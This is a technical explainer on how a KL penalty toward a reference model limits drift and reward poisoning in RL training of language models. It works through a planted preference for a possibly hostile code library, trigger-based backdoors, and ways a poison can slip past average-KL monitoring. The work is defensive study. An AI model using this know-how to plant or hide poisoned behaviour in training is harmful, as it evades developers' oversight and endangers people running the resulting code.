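# How far a KL penalty toward a reference model limits drift and poisoning in behavior that no grader checks

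## What is the KL penalty, and why would it affect behavior that no grader checks?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model that can already write fluent text by scoring the outputs it produces and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to make models better at conversation, mathematics and programming. No score covers everything about an output, so a model trained on a score alone can change in ways nobody wanted. To limit this, developers often subtract from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those of a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

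### The training loop

In each pass through the training loop, the policy receives a prompt and samples several outputs, and a grader scores each one. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. The loop repeats, often on the same prompts. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a run may go over the same few data points hundreds or thousands of times. The grader can be a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, or an ordinary program that checks the answer.

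Suppose a model is trained to write short Python programs, and the grader runs unit tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Many of the tasks involve fetching a web page, and the tests pass whether the program uses library A or library B, so the choice of library is unchecked behavior. It still matters to whoever runs the programs, because B might be slow, abandoned, or maintained by someone hostile.

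Training can change behavior that no grader checks. The grader scores the whole program, and many algorithms then give every token (a word or fragment of a word) the same credit. Lambert describes this for GRPO, an algorithm common in training reasoning models that scores several answers to one prompt against each other. The line that imports the library therefore gets the same credit as the line that solves the problem. If programs with A and programs with B pass equally often, the effects on library choice cancel on average, though any single run can still shift toward one library. If programs with B pass slightly more often, B's share grows. This is drift, and it can happen without bad intent. An attacker who can alter the tasks or the reward can cause the same shift deliberately, which is poisoning, and the unit tests look the same in both cases.

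### Measuring the distance in nats

Suppose the reference model imports A in 90% of its programs and B in 10%, and that after some training the policy imports each half the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for B and ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for A. The KL divergence is the average of these two values, weighted by how often the policy produces each outcome, which is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

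Here is the same sum for other cases, including one where B was a real rarity in the reference.

| Policy's share of B | KL if the reference used B 10% of the time | KL if the reference used B 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 2.76 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 5.89 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 6.91 |

Small shifts add very little KL. Doubling B's share from 10% to 20% adds 0.04 nats. A complete switch adds more KL the rarer the behavior was to begin with, but only logarithmically, so switching completely to a library that started a hundred times rarer than B adds three times as much KL as switching completely to B.

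The KL is averaged over the policy's outputs, not the reference's. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL. It is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference rarely does, and small by comparison when the policy stops doing something the reference sometimes did. A policy that stops using library B entirely has a KL of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. The KL would be the same if the policy stopped including a safety check that the reference included in one program out of ten.

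### The objective

With r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x, and π for the policy, training aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where the KL is averaged over prompts as well. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between nats and reward. At β = 0.1, the complete switch to a library that the reference used 10% of the time costs 0.23, nearly a quarter of what a correct program earns, and brings in nothing if the tests pass equally often with A. (In theory the best policy under this objective is the reference with each output's probability scaled up according to its reward.)

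The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the usual objective for training on human feedback, with the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint as a frequent choice of reference. SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers and normally comes just before reinforcement learning, so the reference is in effect the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can also serve as the reference.

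Nobody can sum over every possible program, so trainers estimate the KL by sampling. They let the policy write an output, compute the probability of each token under both models, and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\text{penalty at token } t \;\approx\; \beta\left(\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

In the 50/50 case above, the import line adds 1.61 nats to the total for a program that imports B and subtracts 0.59 for a program that imports A. Every other token adds its own difference, so in a long program the choice of library is one term among hundreds. Some algorithms subtract this total from the reward, while standard GRPO adds it to the loss.

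The KL penalty is estimated only from the policy's responses to training prompts. If the policy also comes to favor B on prompts that never appear in training, the penalty does not measure that change. A backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, adds nothing to the penalty on prompts without the trigger.

### Where it came from and what it was for

The method was first used outside language. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized divergence from it. (Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists this as work on dialogue agents, but the experiments were on melodies and drug-like molecules.) In the original network's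 melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch, and the training brought that to almost zero. A version trained on the rules alone chose notes that the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, no better than choosing at random from the 38 possible actions. The versions penalized for diverging from the frozen copy stayed closer to what the network had learned from real songs.

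The molecule experiment showed that the KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that is already probable under the frozen copy. The tied model drifted toward simple molecules with a lot of carbon, because those were likely to be valid and scored well on several of the measures, and because carbon was already very probable under the frozen copy. The model's average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

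A little later, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chat models on a fixed set of recorded conversations with people and penalized divergence from a pretrained model. They split the penalty into two parts. One rewards words to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, which keeps replies realistic. The other rewards variety, because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few repeated replies.

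The KL penalty in today's training recipes descends from the one Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps outputs varied. Second, it keeps the policy's outputs close to the text the original GPT-2 writes, which matters because the reward model was trained on such text and its scores mean little far from it. Third, on the story tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

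That last reason amounts to using the penalty to protect qualities no grader scores. This was tested on a task where the reward was an automatic rating of how positive the text sounded. A smaller model trained without the penalty produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks that were almost identical for every story and were rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same rating. So the penalty kept the text readable by keeping it close to the reference, not just by encouraging variety.

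In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β to reach it, a method used earlier in reinforcement learning to control the size of each update. The controller raised β, by at most 2% per step, when the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it when the KL was below. For continuations of 24 tokens, they set the target at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For the summarization tasks they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03.

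In the library example, ten nats would be enough to switch completely to the 10% library four times over, or to the 0.1% library once with some left. A KL target also doesn't limit which behaviors change. This kind of controller even loosens the penalty when the policy stays closer to the reference than planned. That suits an experimenter who wants comparable runs, but it is an odd property in a defense.

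Later work at OpenAI kept the term and settled on the supervised model as the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied it at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model, where gains in the score no longer reflect gains in what people want. None of these stated purposes includes defending against poisoning, because the people who designed the term were worried about unintentional errors in the reward model.

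### Clipping limits the step, not the journey

Many training recipes also use clipping, which is easy to mistake for a KL penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it as part of PPO, for years the standard algorithm for training on human feedback. Clipping compares the policy's probability for a sampled output with the probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Once the ratio has moved past a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the update favors, that sample no longer contributes to the update. Each new batch resets the comparison to the current policy, so clipping does not limit total drift from a fixed reference model.

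Suppose every batch favors library B, and each round multiplies B's share by 1.2, the most the band allows. The share goes from 10% to 12%, then to 14.4%, and reaches 89% after twelve rounds. Because each round stays within the band, only a penalty toward a fixed reference would reflect the total drift of 1.7 nats from the starting policy.

The term "KL penalty" is also ambiguous, because the PPO paper uses it for a penalty on distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference. The coefficient of that penalty doubles or halves to keep each update near a target size. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the gradient of PPO's clipped objective is exactly that of a KL penalty against the previous policy, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample. The clipped and KL-penalty versions of PPO are therefore closely related, and neither refers to the model that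 training started from.

In language model training, the clip may have no effect. Lambert notes that many runs take only one gradient step per batch, and at that step the policy is still identical to the one that generated the data, so the ratio is exactly 1. He cites Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that uses four update passes per batch for its smaller models and one for the largest. With a single step, the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that can hold the policy near its starting point.

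### What stands in the way of a poison that passes every test

The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that would resist a planted preference for library B. The reward term won't resist it, because the programs work and pass the tests, and if the attacker has tampered with the reward, that term reinforces the preference. The KL penalty responds to the change because it compares whole outputs with the reference, even if no grader was designed to check library choice. It penalizes a harmless new coding style at the same rate as a malicious import, because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

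In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained toward whatever people rated worst. Normally that would have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL term, so training still kept the model writing natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent prose, however innocent the prompt. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

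Nobody was attacking that run, and the paper does not report how many nats the model had moved. But the reward was corrupted while the KL penalty was active, and the penalty preserved the grammar while the content went as wrong as it could. The library example is harder for the penalty in that a changed import line is a far smaller departure from the reference than a change of subject in every story, though it may be easier if the reward for B is small and β is large enough to outweigh it. Many recipes for reasoning models now set β to zero, so the penalty gives no protection against an attacker. Where β is above zero, the outcome depends on how much reward the poison adds per nat of divergence from the reference.

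## What does the penalty do in theory to behavior the reward ignores?

Honest training also changes behavior that no grader checks, and it is hard to judge a poison's effect without knowing by how much. For a single prompt and a policy that can give any output any probability, the change can in theory be calculated exactly. The objective from the previous section has one best policy, which a short derivation finds.

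### Solving for the best policy

Write π(y) for the probability of output y on that prompt. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Following the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), differentiate the objective with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

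The first two terms are the gain in the objective when output y becomes slightly more likely. At the optimum this gain has to be the same for every output, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would still raise the total. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

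The best policy is the reference with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is unique because the KL divergence is convex in π. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference. A large β keeps it close to the reference, and a small β concentrates probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. They also show that maximizing the objective is the same thing as minimizing the KL divergence from π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as an identity, with J for the objective:

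$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so a policy falls short of the best possible score by β times its distance from π\*. When β is tiny, a policy can be far from π\* and still score almost as well.

### Outputs with equal rewards keep their ratio

Take two outputs and divide their probabilities under π\*. Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

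If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and, for any β, the outputs keep the ratio they had under the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider this a defect because they want training to bring out rare correct solutions, and lowering β doesn't make those more likely relative to common correct ones. The same property protects a defender against drift in behavior the reward ignores.

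A pass/fail grader gives every passing program the same reward, so the result for pairs extends to the whole group. Among passing programs, the share that imports library A is the same under π\* as under the reference, and the same holds among failing programs. As β shrinks toward zero, π\* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which samples from the reference and throws away everything that fails.

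The result depends on exact ties. A learned reward model returns a real number, and two differently worded answers will hardly ever get the same one. At β = 0.05, a difference of 0.05 in score multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a difference of 0.25 multiplies it by 148. (A bonus that an attacker places on library A works through the same exponential, which is the subject of the next section.)

The result holds for each prompt separately, but it can fail across pooled prompts. Suppose the reference passes task 1 in 90% of attempts and uses A in 10% of its passing programs, while on task 2 it passes in 10% of attempts and uses A in 90% of its passing programs. Pooled over both tasks, 18% of its passing programs use A. If training with a small β continues until the model passes both tasks nearly always, the pooled share rises to about 50%, although the share on each task has not changed.

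### The overall share still moves

Even on a single prompt, the penalty does not keep the share of A among all programs fixed. Suppose the reference passes 20% of the time and uses library A in 50% of its passing programs and 25% of its failing ones, so its overall share of A is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 this factor is 7.39, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.85 and the pass rate to 65%. The overall share of A rises from 30% to 0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 25%, or about 41%.

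| β | Pass rate | Share of A among all programs | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 41% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 48% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1.61 |

Library A's share rose even though nobody rewarded its use and the penalty was on the whole time. It rose because A was more common among the programs that pass, and training made those programs more common. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, learning that a program passed also gives some evidence about which library it used.

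A larger β slows this shift only by lowering the pass rate. Dymetman proves that among all policies with a given pass rate, the tilted reference has the lowest KL. So a policy that passed 65% of the time but kept A at 30% would have a larger penalty than the policy in the table. The rise in A adds nothing to the penalty beyond what the higher pass rate requires.

In this setting, the minimum KL needed to raise the pass rate never exceeds the negative logarithm of the reference's pass rate, here ln 5 = 1.61 nats. Only a cap on drift below that figure limits the pass rate. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), which studies training on verifiable rewards, finds that under its own assumptions the minimum drift grows without limit as the reward approaches its maximum, so every fixed cap on drift also caps the reward. The drift in that proof can occur entirely in the final answer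 while the reasoning before it stays the same, so the total KL is a poor guide to which behavior changed.

A defender can estimate in advance where training with an untampered grader will end up by sampling programs from the reference on the training tasks, keeping those that pass, and counting how many use A on each task. An attacker who can choose the tasks but not change the reward could pick tasks whose passing solutions use A more often. A would then rise even with an untampered grader and the full penalty, but on each task it would stop at the share found by this count.

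### The same β is weaker in GRPO

GRPO scores each answer by its advantage rather than its raw reward. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the best policy under this scoring when the grader is pass/fail. That policy is again the reference multiplied by an exponential, and the exponent depends only on whether the answer passed, so passing answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference.

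At a pass rate p, the gap between the advantages of a passing and a failing answer is 1/√(p(1−p)), compared with a gap of 1 in the raw reward. The gap is 2.5 at a pass rate of 20%, and it widens as the pass rate approaches 100%. With the numbers above and β = 0.5, the pass rate under Mroueh's recursion reaches 97% after one fully solved round and almost 100% after the next. Library A ends at 50%, whereas it would have stopped at 41% under the plain objective with the same β.

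Mroueh assumes that the penalty is the KL divergence from the previous section. GRPO's code estimates it differently, which changes the optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that the estimate acts like a KL divergence averaged over the reference's outputs instead of the policy's. When training settles, each output's reference probability has been multiplied by a non-exponential function that rises with the output's advantage. Two outputs with equal advantage still get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities still matches the reference's. Vojnovic and Yun also suggest that at 0.04, a default β in a widely used training library, the end result may mostly reflect the reward.

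A training run can have a positive β and still have no working penalty, depending on how the code applies it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several implementations. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the right gradient on average. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so in expectation the run has no penalty. A defender who sees β = 0.1 in a configuration file still needs to check whether the code puts the log-ratio in the reward or the loss.

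### With no penalty, the objective leaves the library open

When β is zero, the derivation fails at its first line because the equation no longer contains π. Any policy that writes only passing programs then scores 1, whether it always imports A or never does. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies, so a policy that always writes the same correct program does as well as one that keeps the reference's full variety.

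In theory an arbitrarily small β is enough to break the tie in favor of the filtered model, with A at 50%. In practice a tiny β hardly matters. Switching all the passing programs to A would add ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the KL, a penalty of 0.0007 at β = 0.001. If programs with A passed 0.2 percentage points more often, the gain in reward would outweigh that penalty.

At β = 0, the training procedure determines the choice of library, and the details of the update rule matter a lot. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that an idealized rule, the natural policy gradient, converges to the projection of the starting policy onto the set of optimal ones. For a single prompt, this rule passes through the policies in the table above, with training time in place of 1/β, and ends at the filtered model even with no penalty. Stopping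 such a run early has the same effect as a larger β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the KL reaches a threshold.

Ordinary gradient ascent, by contrast, can widen the gap between equally rewarded outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy with one adjustable number per outcome. The update to each outcome is proportional to its current probability, so of two outcomes with the same above-average reward, the more likely one grows faster, and its larger lead makes later updates more unequal.

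Suppose the policy starts with 12% passing programs that use A, 8% passing programs that use B, and 80% failures, so A makes up 60% of the passing programs. Solving Sinha and colleagues' equation gives A an 84% share when the pass rate reaches 97%, and 89% when it reaches 99%. The penalized optimum and the natural gradient would both leave A at 60%. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on a small grid with several equally good corners, GRPO put most of its probability on a single corner, even with a bonus for randomness.

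If A and B start exactly level, this feedback has nothing to amplify until chance favors one of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) examines that case in classification tasks where several interchangeable tokens count as the same correct answer and the choice among them earns nothing. An even split stays even under the exact gradient, but real training works from samples. With two such tokens, one rewarded sample pushes the sampled token up by half a step and the other down by half a step. These pushes average to zero, but any single update makes the split uneven, and the next update starts from that uneven split. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces the noise without removing it. Two unpoisoned runs that differ only in their random seed could therefore end up preferring different libraries, which makes it hard to tell a planted preference from chance in a single run.

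Shared parameters can also cause drift. The simplified policy has a separate number for each outcome, but a language model uses the same weights for the import line, the rest of the program and every other prompt. An update that makes the model better at parsing web pages can therefore change which library it imports, even if that library is unrelated to whether the program passes. At β = 0, no term in the objective opposes this change.

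### Where real training departs from the formula

With β above zero, the penalty opposes side effects of this kind on the training prompts, but it cannot guarantee the equal-reward result in a real model. This is because the derivation assumes the policy can set each output's probability freely, and a network with shared weights may have no weights that produce π\*.

Dymetman shows how badly this can go in an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference produces a passing sequence 35% of the time. The policy is designed to see only the middle token when it picks the last one, so it cannot copy the first. The filtered model would give 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences whose tokens are not all the same.

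Gradient ascent on the penalized objective, with the KL term computed exactly, moved probability away from those six as β fell. At β = 0.2, three sequences that each repeat one token had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence had 97%. The same short-sighted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only at a lower pass rate. At small β, any gain in the pass rate outweighs closeness to the reference.

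The example has only 27 sequences, far fewer than a language model can produce, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a prediction, not a guarantee. A second version of the example is stronger evidence, because the policy could represent the filtered model perfectly and ordinary gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depends on the optimization path as well as the optimum, and using a low β from the first step is riskier.

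Real runs also stop well before the optimum. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math problems using GRPO with β = 0.1. For any question the reference sometimes answered correctly, the recursion predicts a pass rate near 100%. After one epoch, the average pass rate had risen from 21% to 37.5%, and it had barely changed on questions the reference never got right. The equal-reward result holds at the end point of training and, under the natural gradient, at every step before it. Ordinary gradient ascent with sampled updates doesn't guarantee it before the end point, so when a run stops, the share of A could be above or below the value the formula predicts.

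## How much can a poisoned reward change under a given penalty?

Suppose an attacker adds a small bonus, δ, to the reward for every program that imports library B and leaves the rest of the grading unchanged. For the idealized policy of the previous section, which can give any output any probability, the size of the resulting shift can be calculated exactly from B's starting share and δ/β.

### The odds rule

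The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β). The bonus raises the reward of a program with B from r to r + δ, so its multiplier becomes exp(r/β) × exp(δ/β). Every program with B gains the same extra factor, and no other program gains it. B's odds, meaning the total probability of programs with B divided by the total probability of the rest, therefore grow by that factor too:

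$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\left(\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right)$$

Here q is B's share with the bonus, and p is the share training would have reached without it. If the honest reward does not depend on the library, p is B's share under the reference.

Suppose the reference uses B in 1% of its programs, odds of 1 to 99, and the bonus is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct program. At β = 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of exp(2) = 7.4, and B's final share is about 7%. At β = 0.02, the factor is exp(5) = 148, and B's final share is 60%. At β = 0.005, the factor is exp(20), almost 500 million, and nearly every program uses B. The table gives B's final share for the same bonus and other starting shares.

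| β | B starts at 30% | B starts at 1% | B starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

For a library that starts at 1%, cutting β fivefold turns a small increase in use into almost exclusive use. Researchers use values on both sides of that range. Shah and colleagues tested β from 0.005 to 1, and *hacktrace* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, uses 0.1 in most runs and 0.0001 in a comparison. At 0.0001, a bonus of 0.0007 would raise B from 1% to 90%.

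The rule applies only if the bonus depends on the library itself. Suppose programs with B pass an untampered grader 60% of the time and programs with A pass 50% of the time. B's average reward is 0.1 higher, but at small β the best policy multiplies B's odds by only 1.2, because it can drop the failing programs of both libraries and keep the correct ones. A grader that randomly fails a tenth of the correct programs without B has a much stronger effect. Even the best program without B faces that risk, so among correct programs the best policy multiplies B's odds by exp(0.1/β). A tampered pass/fail grader can therefore give B an average bonus of any size up to 1.

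GRPO differs from the plain objective in ways that mostly help the attacker. It divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges a small bonus. When half the answers pass, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a bonus of 0.1 counts as 0.2. At β = 0.05, that would raise B from 1% to about 36% instead of 7%. The effect grows as training succeeds. Once every answer in a group passes, the answers differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO's advantages stay the same when all rewards are shifted or rescaled, so at that stage a bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.1.

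GRPO's usual KL estimate, which in effect averages over the reference's outputs, also protects less against rare behavior, because it grows only slowly when the policy takes up something the reference seldom did. If Vojnovic and Yun's condition for where training settles is applied without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, a bonus of 0.1 with β = 0.05 raises B from 1% to 51%, or from one in a million to 50%, so B's initial rarity hardly matters. With the division and large groups, they prove that the better rewarded of two answers ends with a probability of at least 1/(1+β²), or 99.75% at β = 0.05, provided the reference gives that answer any probability. Their analysis leaves out clipping and describes an end point that real runs may never reach.

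The odds rule holds only if the reward includes the log-ratio and the code does not divide the reward by its spread. This is practical, since Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in roughly this way. Training was stable at β from 0.05 to 1, although lower values gave better math scores.

### What the shift costs in nats

The same shift can also be measured by how far the policy has to move from the reference, whatever reward caused the move. Sort all possible programs into two groups, those with B and those without. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, guarantees that merging outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. So if B's share goes from p under the reference to q under the policy,

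$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the KL calculated in the first section, where the library was the model's only choice. The inequality shows that the KL over whole programs, whatever their length, is at least this large. Any KL above this minimum comes from changes within the two groups, such as a different way of writing programs with B. When the honest reward is the same for all programs, the policy given by the odds rule makes no such changes, so its KL equals the minimum.

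The next table gives the minimum KL for raising B to 90% and the bonus an attacker would have to add to the reward under the odds rule. A correct program earns a reward of 1.

| B's share under the reference | Least KL to reach 90% (nats) | Bonus needed at β = 0.1 | Bonus needed at β = 0.05 | Bonus needed at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.034 |
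| One in a million | 12.1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

At β = 0.1, an attacker who wants to reinforce a one-in-a-million behavior needs a reward larger than the full reward for a correct program, which a pass/fail grader cannot give. At β = 0.005, the attacker needs a reward of 0.08.

Beyond Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats, figures for the total KL of real runs are scarce. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) plots reward against KL for models trained on human feedback, and one of its comparisons covers only the models with a KL below 5. A budget of 5 nats would allow B to rise from 1% to 90%. Raising a behavior from 30% to 90% would use about a sixth of that budget, while raising the one-in-a-million behavior to 90% would take more than 10 nats.

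Total KL is also a noisy measure. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient on two standard tasks for training on human feedback and plotted each run's final KL against its reward. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to training noise. A defender who checks only total KL is unlikely to notice an extra 0.8 nats.

### Strong against the unfamiliar, weak against the familiar

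The KL needed to make a behavior common depends on how rarely the reference shows it, not on how much harm it does. If the reference already imports a hostile library in 30% of its programs, making that near-universal takes 0.8 nats, while doing the same for a harmless quirk that the reference almost never shows takes 12 nats. This is a problem for code, because models already do many risky things some of the time, such as skipping an input check or choosing an outdated package. The penalty is much better at keeping out behavior that the reference almost never shows, such as a particular secret phrase.

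A second obstacle to changing very rare behavior, separate from the penalty, is that training can only reinforce what the policy samples. The *hacktrace* runs take 120 steps with 8 attempts each, or 960 attempts. A behavior that starts at 1% would turn up about ten times, but a one-in-a-million behavior has roughly one chance in a thousand of turning up at all, and if it never does, a bonus for it has no effect. In Mroueh's small GRPO run, where the reward was not poisoned, success likewise barely moved on questions the reference never solved. So if a poisoned run leaves a very rare behavior unchanged, this is weak evidence that the penalty prevented the change, because the result might have been the same with β at zero.

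A larger β also limits honest learning, but in theory there is a range of β that allows learning from a full-point reward while holding back the effect of a tenth of a point. Suppose the reference solves a task 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, a full point for passing multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and raises the pass rate to 99.6%. A bonus of 0.1 raises the use of library B from 1% to only 2.7%. But if the poisoned bonus is as large as the honest reward, no β can allow one and block the other. The range also assumes the idealized policy, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, raising β lowered performance even where the formula would predict almost no loss.

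### One line in a long answer, a few prompts in a large set

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer while the penalty is spread along its tokens. In a long answer, this makes one consequential choice hard to see. Suppose honest training has changed a 1,000-token program by an average of 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 10 nats. Taking the import line from 1% B to 90% B adds 3.8 nats, which raises the average to only about 0.014. The penalty still applies to the import line at the full rate, so the policy needs as large a bonus as before. But if the training log reports KL per token, the change is easy to mistake for ordinary drift. If the developer has set a target for total KL, honest changes in wording and the poison both count toward it.

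Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. If B rises from 1% to 90% on 2% of the prompts and doesn't change on the rest, the average KL rises by 2% of 3.8 nats, or 0.076 nats. At β = 0.05, this lowers the average objective by about 0.004.

With a fixed β, a bonus of 0.1 on 2% of prompts moves B on those prompts exactly as far as it would if the attacker had poisoned all of them. The reward and the KL penalty are both averaged over prompts, so the dilution shrinks both by the same factor, and the odds rule holds on each prompt separately. The dilution does help the attacker when a developer relies on a limit or a target for average KL. The poison adds only 0.076 nats to that average, which is hard to notice next to a target of 6 nats, and a controller that adjusts β would hardly react. A developer could instead check the largest per-prompt KL values, where a jump of 3.8 nats is more likely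 to stand out.

It matters a great deal whether the policy can tell the poisoned prompts apart. Suppose an attacker corrupts a random 2% of all gradings, with nothing in the prompt to mark them. The policy then has to raise B everywhere or nowhere. The expected bonus falls to 0.002 while the penalty applies on every prompt, so at β = 0.05 B's odds grow by only 4%. If the poisoned prompts instead share a recognizable topic or a trigger, the policy can confine the change to them and collect the full bonus there. A fixed penalty is therefore quite effective against scattered corruption of the reward, and much less so against a backdoor with the same number of poisoned examples. (If GRPO rescales the rewards, even the scattered kind can count for more than this.)

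The penalty is computed only on training prompts, and the odds rule makes no prediction about other prompts. A preference for B learned on 2% of the training prompts may or may not spread to similar prompts elsewhere. The only way to find out is to sample from both models on prompts outside training and compare.

### Rewards without a ceiling

So far the bonus has been small, but a learned reward model's scores have no fixed maximum, and its errors can in principle be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

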